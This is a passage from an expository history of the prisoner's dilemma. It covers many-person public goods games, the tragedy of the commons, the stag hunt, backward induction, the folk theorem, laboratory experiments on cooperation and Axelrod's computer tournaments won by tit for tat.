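
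Economists and psychologists usually study the many-person version as the public goods game. Each of *n* players starts with an endowment *E* and either contributes it or keeps it. The experimenter multiplies the contributions by a number *m* and divides the result equally among all players, including those who gave nothing.

Suppose *j* of the other players contribute. A player who also contributes gets *m*(*j* + 1)*E*/*n*, and a player who withholds gets *E* + *mjE*/*n*. The difference in favor of withholding is

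*E* − *mE*/*n* = *E*(1 − *m*/*n*),

which does not depend on *j*. Withholding therefore dominates whenever *m* is less than *n*. If all contribute, each gets *mE*, which is more than *E* whenever *m* is greater than 1. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when *m* lies between 1 and *n*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets the limits at 2 and *nE* instead, but these cannot be right. With four players, an endowment of $12 and a multiplier of 5, a player would get back $15 from a contribution of $12, so contributing would dominate.

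With a multiplier of 2, each of the four players gets back only $6 of the $12 he or she contributes:

| Others who contribute | Payoff for contributing | Payoff for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6 | $12 |
| 1 | $12 | $18 |
| 2 | $18 | $24 |
| 3 | $24 | $30 |

Withholding pays $6 more in every row. If all four withhold, each ends up with $12, but each would have had $24 if all had contributed. The formula also reflects Olson's point about group size. If *m* stays the same while *n* grows, the contributor's own share shrinks, so a multiplier that made contributing worthwhile in a group of five no longer does so in a group of a thousand.

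This game also differs from an arms race. If one player withholds, the other three still get $18 each, more than the $12 they would have had if nobody had contributed, although each of them would still be tempted to withhold. In an arms race, a single power that keeps its weapons can leave the others worse off than if all had stayed armed. The philosopher Philip Pettit called such a player a foul dealer. A group may put up with a few free riders, but it has good reason to refuse to disarm while even one foul dealer remains.

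In 1973, the economist Thomas Schelling, whom Olson had thanked as his most helpful critic, showed how to graph many-person dilemmas, with one curve for the payoff from cooperating and another for the payoff from defecting. The psychologist Robyn Dawes compared this approach with others, including his own model of the commons. In *Formal Models of Dilemmas in Social Decision-making*, Dawes (1974) built on work by Henry Hamburger to prove that a game like the one in the table is equivalent to each player playing a two-person prisoner's dilemma with each of the others, making a single choice for all of them. Here the two-person game has a T of $10, an R of $8, a P of $4 and an S of $2. A player who withholds while one of the other three contributes gets $10 + $4 + $4, the $18 in the table. The games are equivalent only if each additional cooperator changes the payoffs by the same amount.

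Dawes also corrected Garrett Hardin's arithmetic. Hardin had put the herdsman's gain from another animal at nearly +1 and his share of the damage at a fraction of −1. Dawes (1980), in *Social Dilemmas*, pointed out that the total damage must be greater than 1 for there to be a dilemma, since otherwise the herdsmen as a group lose nothing. In his example, ten men each graze a 1,000-pound bull. If one man adds a second bull, the weight of every animal falls to 900 pounds. He then has 1,800 pounds of cattle instead of 1,000, but the total falls from 10,000 pounds to 9,900.

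Dawes applied the same reasoning to pollution in *The Commons Dilemma Game*, using the example of drivers deciding whether to buy anti-pollution devices for their cars. A driver who does without one saves the whole price and breathes only a tiny part of the extra pollution. In *The Decision to Pollute* (1973), Delay, Dawes and Chaplin called the commons dilemma a variant of the prisoner's dilemma. By 1980 Dawes was applying the idea to energy use, wage demands, soldiers in battle and assistant professors who publish too many mediocre papers.

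### The case for the state

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people without a government live in a war of all against all, and that they should submit to a ruler strong enough to end it. In the introduction to *The Possibility of Cooperation*, the political theorist Michael Taylor wrote that Hobbes treated only a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, while Hume allowed for the passage of time and recognized that group size matters.

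The state can help people out of such dilemmas. If the four players in the table vote on whether to make contributions compulsory, each votes yes, because each gets $24 with compulsion and $12 without it, and nobody can vote to exempt only themselves. Enforcement costs money, however. If the players pay a collector $8 between them, each is left with $22. They gain from compulsion as long as it costs less than $48 in total, and Dawes noted that real enforcement may cost more than cooperation is worth. He also cited evidence that people fared best under the governments least like the one Hobbes proposed, although others replied that those countries had been lucky in their natural resources.

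The earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy denies that creating a state in the first place is a prisoner's dilemma, because nobody can free ride on the existence of a state. Even a thief wants one, since without it other people would produce nothing worth stealing. On this view, the difficulty is agreeing on one ruler among several candidates, when everyone would rather have some ruler than none. The argument is persuasive if everyone simply prefers to have a state, but less so if founding one requires some people to risk their lives for the rest, because each would then prefer that somebody else take the risk.

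### How well the model fits

Voting is a common example of a many-person prisoner's dilemma, but it does not meet the strict definition because staying home is not always the better choice. Suppose 25 people support a proposal that needs 13 votes to pass, and each finds voting a small nuisance. If exactly 12 others vote, a supporter does better by voting too. The game has an equilibrium in which nobody votes, but also equilibria in which exactly 13 people do, since any of the 13 who stayed home would cause the proposal to fail, and a 14th vote would change nothing. In a national election, however, the chance of casting the deciding vote is so small that self-interested people would in practice do better to stay home.

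The pasture may not fit either. Dawes gave the effect of only one extra bull. If each further bull takes another 100 pounds off every animal, a herdsman gains 800 pounds by adding a bull when none of the others has, 700 when one has, and nothing when eight have. When all nine others have, he loses 100 pounds. Adding a bull is then no longer the dominant strategy, and the herdsmen may stop after adding eight. By that point 18 bulls weigh 200 pounds each, and the total has fallen from 10,000 pounds to 3,600. The pasture is close to ruin even though the game is not a prisoner's dilemma. It is closer to chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each wants the other to swerve.

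The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes further differences. A pasture can feed a few cows without harm, and once it is ruined, more cows do no further damage. If every herdsman keeps his cow away, the pasture is wasted. The group therefore does best well short of universal cooperation, unlike in the public goods game. So the encyclopedia defines a milder prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting is at least as good as cooperating however many others cooperate, and sometimes better.

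The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* nevertheless classes the tragedy of the commons as a many-person prisoner's dilemma. The two entries differ because they make different assumptions about the pasture's payoffs. The free-rider entry also warns against treating every free-rider problem as a prisoner's dilemma. For example, a citizen may prefer not to pay for a police force that millions of others support, but would join a neighborhood patrol if there were no police. Climate change is a prisoner's dilemma at most among nations rather than individuals, because a rich old person who burns less fuel mainly helps younger and future people, who cannot return the favor.

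The economists Robert Sugden and Ken Binmore raise a more basic objection. Joint cooperation is not an equilibrium in a true prisoner's dilemma, so the problem as stated has no solution. They conclude that the game cannot represent cooperation that is difficult but possible.

Skyrms, the philosopher who traced Nash's ideas in later game theory, has instead drawn attention to the stag hunt, which comes from a passage in Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both take part, but either can catch a hare alone:

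| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Row hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Row hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

It is an equilibrium for both to hunt stag, since a hunter who left for a hare would get 3 instead of 4, and also for both to hunt hare, since a hunter who went after the stag alone would get nothing. The obstacle to cooperation is now doubt about the other hunter, not temptation. The expected payoff from hunting stag is 4 times the probability that the other hunter joins in, so it exceeds the certain 3 from hunting hare only if that probability is above three quarters. Two governments that both prefer joint disarmament to superiority are in the same position, and inspections that reassure each about the other might be enough for them to disarm.

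Defenders of the prisoner's dilemma can accept Sugden and Binmore's point. Luce and Raiffa had already traced the trouble to the rules, and the game shows which rules have to change. The stag hunt also leaves out the temptation to defect when others cooperate, which makes many real cases hard. In a city where one more dirty car makes no noticeable difference, each driver would still save money by skipping the anti-pollution device after everyone else had bought one. The stag hunt does fit a lake that a single polluter would spoil, because nobody gains by spoiling it.

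The two games can also describe the same relationship. Take the first table in this history, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and suppose that after every play there is a three-in-four chance of another. Each player chooses at the start between grim trigger and constant defection. Their expected totals are:

| | Column plays grim trigger | Column always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays grim trigger** | 12, 12 | 3, 8 |
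| **Row always defects** | 8, 3 | 4, 4 |

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, players are tempted to defect in each round, but the choice between grim trigger and constant defection for the whole relationship can be a stag hunt. A player who expects the other to play grim trigger should play it too, and one who expects constant defection should defect.

### Changing the rules

Garrett Hardin's readers often concluded that a shared resource must either pass into private hands or come under government control. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, described villages, fishing grounds and irrigation systems whose users had instead made and enforced their own rules. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule written down in 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter.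 Neighbors could easily check whether a villager was following the rule, and the pasture lasted for centuries.

Ostrom objected to treating people as if they were as helpless as the prisoners in the story, who cannot talk to each other or alter the district attorney's offer. Suppose the four players in the table can change their situation by signing a contract that requires everyone to contribute and pays a monitor $4 to check. The contract takes effect only if all four sign. If the other three sign, the fourth player gets $23 by signing and $12 by refusing. If any of the others refuses, the contract never takes effect and signing costs nothing, so signing is never worse than refusing and is sometimes better.

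Olson had considered such an arrangement and rejected it for large groups. If every signature is necessary, each player can demand a bribe for signing, and the group may never reach an agreement. If some signatures are unnecessary, each person has a reason to leave the signing to others. Ostrom's evidence does not contradict him here, because she deliberately chose resources used by relatively small groups, of 50 to 15,000 people. Her cases are evidence against Garrett Hardin's conclusion that a commons brings ruin to everyone, since some users restrained themselves without an outside authority. It is much less certain that her findings apply to the atmosphere, which has billions of users.

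Bruns (2018), in *From Tragedy to Win-win*, describes such changes as moves from one game to another. With the payoffs in the first table, a fine of 3 for defecting against a cooperator lowers T from 5 to 2. This is less than the 3 for joint cooperation, so the temptation to defect disappears and the game becomes a stag hunt. If the victim also receives 2 in compensation, S rises from 0 to 2. This is more than the 1 for joint defection, so players no longer have to fear being the only one to cooperate, and cooperation dominates. A community that can do only one of these is still in a better position than before, but its members may need to trust one another.

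Dawes added that people cooperate partly because they care about more than the material payoff. Many vote, give money to public television and would not rob a bank even if they were sure to escape. He therefore argued that Garrett Hardin's conclusion does not follow from the pasture's payoffs alone.

### What historians make of the rise

More than a thousand articles on the prisoner's dilemma appeared in the 1960s and 1970s. Amadae's *Prisoners of Reason* (2015) reports that use of the phrase rose steadily from 1960 to 1995 and then leveled off. Axelrod's book on the repeated game, *The Evolution of Cooperation*, came out during that rise, in 1984. Search engine counts are less reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reported 106,000 results on Google Scholar in 2014 and 62,000 in 2025, although scholars had kept publishing on the game.

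S. M. Amadae, a historian of political thought, connects the game's rise with nuclear strategy and market-minded politics. She starts from RAND, which took up game theory because it might help in planning for nuclear war. In her account, the game reverses the logic of Adam Smith's invisible hand, since people who pursue their own interests produce a result that is worse for everyone. She argues that this result comes from game theory's assumptions about what people want, and that theorists carried those assumptions from nuclear deterrence into their accounts of government and the social contract. She relies largely on the published work of strategists, economists and political theorists.

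In *The World the Game Theorists Made* (2015), the historian of science Paul Erickson uses archives and published work to trace game theory from military research to the Michigan institute where Rapoport worked and on to evolutionary biology. He stresses how differently each field used the theory. Researchers took the parts they could use and often dropped the rest. Biologists, for example, kept the payoff matrix but did not need players who reason.

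The documents behind the many-person dilemma support parts of both Amadae's and Erickson's accounts. Olson wrote a study of military alliances for RAND in 1966, and Dawes prepared his 1974 paper for the Office of Naval Research and the Advanced Research Projects Agency, so the military was still funding this work more than twenty years after Flood's memorandum. But Olson took his main argument from the economics of competitive markets and public spending, and Garrett Hardin took his example of a shared pasture from an 1833 essay. Rapoport used the game to criticize the arms race, and Dawes's paper for the military is about cattle, pollution and poker chips. Amadae explains well why RAND took up game theory, but Erickson better explains how the dilemma came to stand for so many different problems.

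## Whether rational players can cooperate over many rounds

Nash pointed out in his comment on the penny game that rational players who know they will play a hundred rounds face a very different game from those who do not know how many they will play. Game theorists later generalized both parts of his argument, that rational players defect in every round when they know when the game will end and may cooperate when they do not. People often cooperate even when they know which round is the last, so theorists also looked for assumptions under which rational players would do the same, and economists have tested their explanations in the laboratory.

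### Backward induction

The argument for constant defection covers any known number of rounds. If one round is left, the players face a single prisoner's dilemma, and defection gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Suppose that rational players always defect in the last *n* rounds, whatever has happened before, and consider the round just before those. Neither player's choice in that round can change what follows, so it affects only that round's payoffs, and defection again gives a higher payoff. Rational players therefore defect in the last *n* + 1 rounds as well. Since the claim is true of one round, it is true of two, then three, and so on up to any known number.

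The proof needs four assumptions:

- Both players know how many rounds there are.
- Each cares only about his or her own total payoff.
- Each is rational in every round, including rounds that rational players would reach only by mistake.
- Each knows that the other meets these conditions, knows that the other knows it, and so on, and continues to believe it whatever the other has done.

In the last round of a 100-round game, as in a single play, a player needs to know only his or her own payoffs to see that defecting is best. In round 99, a player must also know that the other is rational and so will defect in round 100 whatever happens now. In round 98, each must also know that the other knows this. Each earlier round adds another step, so the argument for defecting in the first round requires 99 steps of such knowledge.

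Nash's own argument assumes less, but it still assumes that each player has correctly predicted the other's strategy. Backward induction is an attempt to explain how they could predict it.

### The folk theorem

In 1959, Robert Aumann analyzed games with no last round, in which players care about their long-run average payoff and may change their plans in groups. James Friedman's 1971 analysis covers players who discount future payoffs and act alone. Game theorists call such results folk theorems because the basic idea circulated among them before anyone published it.

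A player who always defects is sure of at least P in every round. According to the folk theorem, any average payoffs that the players can jointly achieve can occur in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than P and the discount factor is close enough to 1.

This allows for some very unequal arrangements. Take payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, with a 90% chance of another round after each. Suppose that Column always cooperates, Row cooperates only in every other round, and any departure from this pattern makes both defect forever. Row averages 4 a round and Column 1.5, but Column still does better by keeping to the pattern. In a round when Row is due to defect, Column can expect a total of 14.2 by cooperating and 10 by defecting. In a round when Row is due to cooperate, the totals are 15.8 and 14. The arrangement is therefore an equilibrium, and so are the same arrangement with the roles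 reversed, full cooperation and constant defection.

The theorem shows that cooperation is possible but gives no reason to expect it. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) quotes the economist Jean Tirole, who called the number of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches." To choose among these equilibria, economists have often assumed that players will settle on one that is best for them jointly.

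### Ways around a known ending

In Radner's near-equilibria, players ignore small gains and can cooperate almost to the end. But they can also defect throughout, so near-equilibrium, like the folk theorem, doesn't predict whether they will cooperate.

Neyman's 1985 model limits what players can keep track of. Each player is a machine that moves between a fixed number of internal states according to what the opponent does. Grim trigger needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. In a 100-round game, a machine that cooperates 99 times and then defects must count the rounds, which takes a hundred states. A machine with only ninety must make its first defection against grim trigger by round 90 or not at all. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a machine that defects in round 90 gains 2 points once but loses 2 in each of the ten remaining rounds, so it does better to cooperate throughout.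 The model suits people who follow simple habits, but it does not fit Alchian and Williams, who knew when the end was near and planned for it.

The most influential explanation comes from David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson, in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982). They kept the players rational and the number of rounds known, but dropped the assumption that the players' rationality is common knowledge. Each player thinks there is a small chance that the other follows a strategy such as tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, rather than calculating what is best for themselves.

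A short calculation shows why a small chance can matter. Suppose that there are ten rounds, and that Row thinks Column follows grim trigger with probability *p* and otherwise always defects. (Grim trigger keeps the arithmetic simpler, because a player who has defected can win back a tit-for-tat opponent.) Row compares two plans:

| Row's plan | Total against grim trigger | Total against constant defection | Average |
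|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 14 | 10 | 10 + 4*p* |
| Cooperate until Column defects, but defect in round 10 | 32 | 9 | 9 + 23*p* |

Cooperating is better if *p* is more than 1/19, or just over 5 percent. With a hundred rounds, the threshold falls to about half a percent. Row risks one point in the first round to find out whether Column will cooperate, and the possible reward grows with the length of the game.

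A rational Column who knows this has a reason to act like a grim trigger player. A game of three rounds is enough to show how. Suppose each player thinks there is a one-in-six chance that the other follows grim trigger. In one equilibrium, rational players cooperate in the first round with probability one fifth. By Bayes' rule, a player who has just cooperated follows grim trigger with probability

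(1/6) / (1/6 + 5/6 × 1/5) = 1/2.

If both players cooperated in the first round, rational players cooperate again in the second and defect in the third. Cooperating in the second round gives a rational player 3, and defecting in the third then gives 5 or 1 with equal chances, for an average total of 6. Defecting in the second round gives 5 and then 1, also 6, so a rational player loses nothing by continuing to cooperate. In the first round, cooperating and defecting are both worth 13/3 on average, which is why rational players are willing to choose at random. In long games, this uncertainty is limited to the last few rounds, and rational players can cooperate with confidence until then.

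The result depends on what kind of irrationality the players suspect. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues point out in *Cooperation without Reputation* (1996) that a reputation for cooperating is worthless if the suspected type cooperates unconditionally, because that type cooperates with defectors too. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin showed in 1986 that a suitable choice of suspected type can support almost any outcome the folk theorem allows.

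### Whether backward induction defeats itself

In 1989 Cristina Bicchieri, and Pettit and Sugden writing together, argued that backward induction fails even if its assumptions are true at the start. Suppose Row cooperates in the first round. Under backward induction, a rational player with the assumed knowledge would never do so. Column must now doubt that Row is rational, or that Row thinks Column is rational, or some further belief the players are assumed to have about each other's rationality. Column then can't be sure that Row will defect in every later round, and might cooperate for a while to see what happens. If Row can foresee this, cooperating in the first round might benefit Row.

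The fourth assumption, that players keep their beliefs whatever happens, is at fault. If common knowledge of rationality implies defection, the players cannot still have that knowledge after someone cooperates. Bicchieri drew the odd conclusion that backward induction works better when players know less, since players with just enough knowledge to work out their own moves never face the contradiction. Skyrms also stressed that a player's plan depends on how the other would revise beliefs after a surprise, which rationality alone does not determine.

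One reply treats every surprising move as an accident, which gives no information about later moves. This is reasonable for a single odd move but hard to believe of twenty in a row. John Broome and Wlodek Rabinowicz offered a better reply in 1999 for the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or to let a pot of money grow. They assumed only that the players believe in one another's rationality at the start and keep that belief as long as nobody makes an irrational move. From this they showed that the first player stops at once.

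Even where this repair fails, the objection does not show that rational players should cooperate, and Pettit and Sugden claimed only that the case for defection is unproved. A player who cooperates unexpectedly still needs a reason to think the other will cooperate in return, since the other might take the move for a blunder and exploit it. The 1982 model provides that reason by specifying what a player would conclude from seeing the other cooperate.

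### Testing the reputation model

In the psychologists' experiments of the 1960s, each pair usually played one long game, so the subjects could not learn how such games end. Later economists had subjects play many matches of several rounds each, with a new partner for each match.

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller (1993) had every subject make 200 choices. One group played twenty matches of ten rounds. Another changed partners after every round, so nobody could build a reputation. Two more groups played ten-round matches knowing that they might face a computer playing tit for tat. The chance of this was one in two for one group and one in a thousand for the other. Andreoni and Miller concluded that the responses strongly supported the reputation model. They also thought that subjects came with some "homemade altruism", a natural tendency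 to cooperate.

Cooper and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion. Forty students at the University of Iowa played twenty single games, each against a new opponent, in an order that kept anyone's choices from affecting their later opponents. Another thirty played ten single games for practice, then two ten-round matches. Points gave each student a chance of winning a dollar. In the single games, the first group cooperated on 38 percent of moves in the first ten games and 22 percent in the last ten. In the ten-round matches, the second group cooperated on 52 percent of moves in the first match and 57 percent in the second.

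The reputation model predicts the higher rate of cooperation in matches, but the details do not fit. If each player keeps up a pretense until the end, nobody cooperates after a defection and no rational player cooperates in the last round. Only 3 of the 30 pairs behaved this way. In the version that Cooper and colleagues calculated, cooperation should have fallen from almost 70 percent in the first round to below 10 percent by the fifth, but it stayed above 50 percent through the ninth, and 14 of the 60 choices in the last round were cooperative. Altruism does not fully explain the cooperation in the matches either, because Cooper and colleagues classed only about one student in eight as an altruist, based on the single games.

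The two studies disagree partly because they use different evidence. A decline in average cooperation toward the end of a match fits the reputation model, but the average can decline smoothly even if hardly any pair follows the model.

### What players learn

Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker found in 1986 that players defected earlier as they gained experience, while Andreoni and Miller found that they defected later. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) tried to explain the conflict by reanalyzing data from five earlier studies, with 340 subjects, and running their own experiment at New York University.

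Their students played up to thirty matches of either four or eight rounds. Joint cooperation always paid 51 and joint defection 39. In the hard version, a lone defector got 87 and the cooperator 5, and in the easy version these payoffs were 63 and 22. To compare the versions, Embrey and colleagues asked how sure a player would have to be that the other was playing grim trigger before grim trigger became better than constant defection. The same calculation applies to the stag hunt. The rates below are for the second half of the session:

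| Version | Confidence needed | Cooperated in first round | Cooperated in last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, 4 rounds | 100% | 20% | 3% |
| Hard, 8 rounds | 41% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 88% | 3% |

Many researchers believed that people cooperate more in long games because they cannot reason back through so many steps. The two middle versions tested this explanation. Eight rounds take more steps than four, but the students' first-round cooperation did not differ significantly between these versions. Cooperation depended on how much a player stood to gain by trusting the other compared with the risk. A longer game raises the gain but not the risk, since a player who follows grim trigger can be exploited only once.

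Beginners switched between cooperating and defecting. With experience, most cooperated until a certain round, or until the other player defected, and defected from then on. This made them cooperate more in the early rounds. But each player then did best by defecting one round before the other. In the easy eight-round version, the round in which cooperation usually broke down moved earlier by about one round for every ten matches. Studies that ended at different points had therefore observed different parts of the same process.

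People learn in the direction that backward induction predicts, but slowly. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student and simulated a thousand matches. In the easy eight-round version, first-round cooperation was still above 80 percent long past the point where the real sessions ended. In the other versions it soon fell below 10 percent. When they gave the harder payoffs to simulated students from the easy version, cooperation fell below 10 percent within fifty matches, so the payoffs mattered more than who was playing.

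In the continuous one-minute games that Friedman and Oprea ran, the median student responded to a defection in about 0.6 seconds. A defector therefore gained almost nothing, and in 82 percent of cases before the last ten seconds, the defector went back to cooperating. The median rate of joint cooperation ranged from 81 to 93 percent, depending on the payoffs. When students could respond only eight times, it ranged from zero to 75 percent.

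Friedman and Oprea adapted Radner's model to explain this. If S is 0 and R is 10, and a player needs a fraction *τ* of the period to react, the model predicts a median rate of

1 − √2 × T*τ* / (R − P).

For the payoffs most favorable to cooperation (T = 14 and P = 4), the formula gives cooperation rates of 97 percent in continuous time and 59 percent with eight stages, while the students' rates were 93 and 75 percent. For the least favorable payoffs (T = 18 and P = 8), it gives 87 percent and zero, while the students' rates were 81 percent and zero. The formula relies on strong simplifying assumptions, and Friedman and Oprea derived it after seeing these results. The model passed a stricter test when they later found, as it had predicted, that cooperation rises with the number of stages.

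### Games with no known end

To imitate an endless game, experimenters let chance end a match after any round, with a probability that the subjects know. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced the method in 1978 and found only a weak effect. Their subjects played each version once, though, and Dal Bó and Fréchette suspected that they had needed practice. They pooled 15 later papers, with 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices, and estimated how experienced players would have behaved with the 1978 payoffs. The figures are rates of cooperation in the first round:

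| Chance of another round | 1978 result | Estimate for a first match | Estimate for a 15th match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 19% | 49% | 20% |
| 50% | 30% | 55% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 36% | 62% | 81% |

Experienced players responded strongly to the chance of another round, but beginners hardly did. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared matches of uncertain length with matches that had a fixed number of rounds and the same expected length. He found more cooperation when the end was uncertain, so the length of the game alone does not explain the response.

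The pooled data also bear on Nash's condition for grim trigger. By the seventh match, 14 percent of subjects cooperated in the first round where the chance of continuing was too low for cooperation to be an equilibrium, and 49 percent did where it was high enough. But hardly anyone cooperated in some versions that met the condition, which counts against economists' usual assumption that players will find the best equilibrium. Nash's condition leaves out S, the payoff for being exploited, because two players who trust each other never receive it. Real players who doubt each other do worry about S, and they cooperated less when being exploited cost them more. Cooperation was common only where even a player with serious doubts about the other would do better to try it.

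Many subjects used strategies like the one Nash described. In four of five studies that Dal Bó and Fréchette compare, constant defection, grim trigger and tit for tat together accounted for between 71 and 89 percent of play, and grim trigger alone for between 5 and 43 percent. When the experimenters sometimes misreported a player's move to the other player, subjects became more forgiving. They often waited for two or three apparent defections before punishing, or went back to cooperating after punishing.

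Recent studies have tested repeated dilemmas outside the university laboratory. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) reports on a public goods game played by 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages, in anonymous groups of five. In each of ten rounds, a player could contribute up to 12 lempiras, which the researchers doubled and shared among the group, so a contributor got back only 40 percent of what he or she gave. The players did not know how many rounds there would be. Groups settled into lasting high or low cooperation, much as Rapoport and Chammah's pairs had locked in. This is what one would expect if a repeated game has many equilibria and early moves decide which one a group reaches.

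Signaling can also help players get out of a bad pattern. *Real-time Facial Communication Restores Cooperation After Defection in Social Dilemmas* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs played at least 30 rounds, after which each round had a 10 percent chance of being the last. Cooperation recovered after a defection when the players could see each other's faces. With the study's payoffs of 80, 60, 20 and 0, grim trigger can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least one in three, so cooperation was an equilibrium even without the faces. Seeing each other may have helped the players return to it, which Alchian and Williams had to do through their choices of row and column.

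Letting players pay to punish one another is another possible remedy, but in the experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette review, it raised cooperation without raising average earnings. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) examined when punishment helps and when it does harm. It covered 7,100 people and 360 sets of conditions, each tested with and without punishment.

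### Changing partners

The results from the Iowa students support Nash's prediction about rotating the players, since those who met a new opponent each time cooperated less than half as often as those who kept a partner for ten rounds. But cooperation among the rotating players did not fall to zero, the rate his equilibrium requires. In the pooled data, 5 to 42 percent of people still cooperated in their seventh single game, depending on the payoffs.

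In theory, players can cooperate even if they keep changing partners. In 1992 the economist Michihiro Kandori showed that strangers can sustain cooperation in a small enough group if anyone who meets a defector starts defecting too. Defection then spreads until it reaches the person who started it, so nobody gains by being the first to defect. John Duffy and Jack Ochs tested this with groups of 6 and 14 whose players changed partners at random after every round and had a 90 percent chance of another round. Cooperation was an equilibrium in both groups, but it soon fell to about the level of single games. It rose slightly among pairs who stayed together.

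Gabriele Camera and Marco Casari found more cooperation in groups of four, though their payoffs would have produced a good deal of cooperation even in a single game. When players could see each other's past choices, 89 percent cooperated in the second round with a new partner who had cooperated with someone else, and 62 percent with one who had defected. With the same partner as before, the figures were 96 and 40 percent. People punished defectors on behalf of others, but reacted more strongly when they had suffered themselves. Nash's prediction is most accurate when players cannot identify each other, and becomes less accurate as the group gets smaller and better informed.

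### Alchian and Williams beside later players

Over a hundred plays of the penny game, grim trigger beats constant defection for Alchian if he thinks there is more than a 2 percent chance that Williams will play it too. For Williams, the threshold is 3 percent. With thresholds this low, cooperation should have been easy, yet the two men took most of the session to start cooperating steadily.

Alchian and Williams resembled other beginners in this. In the three earlier studies with ten-round matches that Embrey and colleagues reanalyzed, subjects cooperated on between 17 and 52 percent of moves in their first match, and most did not yet follow a fixed plan for when to stop cooperating. Alchian and Williams cooperated more often, but they had ten times as many rounds to learn what the other would do, and they ended with the pattern that experienced players use. Later evidence suggests that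 if they had played more hundred-round games, they would have started cooperating sooner and, very gradually, stopped sooner.

The later experiments are less useful for understanding the dispute over shares. Embrey and colleagues, Cooper and colleagues, and Friedman and Oprea all gave both players the same payoffs, so no player had Alchian's reason to complain.

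## Axelrod's tournaments and their later correction

The folk theorem allows so many equilibria in a long game that it gives a player little guidance, and no single strategy does best against every opponent. Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, asked which strategies do well against a wide range of opponents. He thought the laboratory studies could not answer this, because nearly all their subjects were new to the game. In 1979 he invited game theorists to send him computer programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) presented the first results as a "primer" on playing well, and *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) brought his work together.

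### The two tournaments

Fourteen entries came from psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each program played 200 rounds with every other program, a copy of itself, and a program that chose at random. Axelrod ran the tournament five times and ranked the programs by their average points per match. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would score 600 each, and two that always defected would score 200 each.

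Anatol Rapoport, who had run the three-hundred-play experiments at Michigan, won with tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It was the simplest program submitted, and it averaged 504 points. Axelrod called a program "nice" if it never defected first, or did so only in the last couple of rounds. The eight nice programs took the first eight places, with averages from 472 to 504, and the best of the others averaged 401. James Friedman's nice program, grim trigger, finished seventh.

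Axelrod then sent out a detailed analysis of the results and invited entries for a second tournament. He received 62 entries from six countries, and the entrants ranged from a ten-year-old hobbyist to professors of physics and evolutionary biology. Each round had a 0.346 percent chance of being the last, so nobody could plan to defect in the last round. In practice, Axelrod drew five match lengths at random, averaging 151 rounds, and used them for every pair. Anyone could submit tit for tat, but only Rapoport did, and it won again.

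### How tit for tat won without winning a match

Tit for tat can never finish a match ahead. It defects only after the other player has defected, so it never has more lone defections than the other player. With Axelrod's payoffs it either ties or finishes 5 points behind.

The mathematician Johann Joss entered a variation that defects 10 percent of the time after the other player cooperates. One of its matches against tit for tat went like this:

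| Rounds | Moves | Tit for tat | Joss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Both cooperate | 15 | 15 |
| 6–24 | They take turns defecting alone, Joss first | 45 | 50 |
| 25–200 | Both defect | 176 | 176 |
| **Total** | | **236** | **241** |

Joss's program defected unprovoked in round 6. Tit for tat copied the defection, Joss's program copied it back, and the two alternated until Joss's program defected unprovoked again in round 25, after which both defected for the rest of the match. Joss's program won the match by 5 points, but its defections lowered its own score in many other matches, and it averaged only 304. Tit for tat lost this match and several others, but it scored about 600 with its own copy and with each of the other seven nice programs. It won the tournament because Axelrod ranked programs by points rather than by matches won.

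### Evolution and the four lessons

Axelrod also simulated what would happen if successful programs became more common. In each generation, a program's share of the population grew or shrank according to its average score. Tit for tat led from the start and was still growing fastest after a thousand generations. A program by Paul Harrington, the only one in the top fifteen that was not nice, grew for about two hundred generations. It then died out because the weak programs it exploited were disappearing.

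Axelrod and the evolutionary biologist William Hamilton applied these ideas to living things in a 1981 article in *Science*, which the book reprints in revised form. They asked whether cooperation could survive once everyone practiced it, and how it could start among defectors.

Suppose everyone plays tit for tat. A newcomer who always defects gains nothing if the discount factor *d* is at least (T − R)/(T − P), the condition for grim trigger. But tit for tat also forgives, so a newcomer can defect and cooperate in turn, earning T, S, T, S and so on. This is no better than steady cooperation if

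T + *d*S ≤ R + *d*R, or *d* ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, grim trigger needs a *d* of 1/2, but tit for tat needs 2/3.

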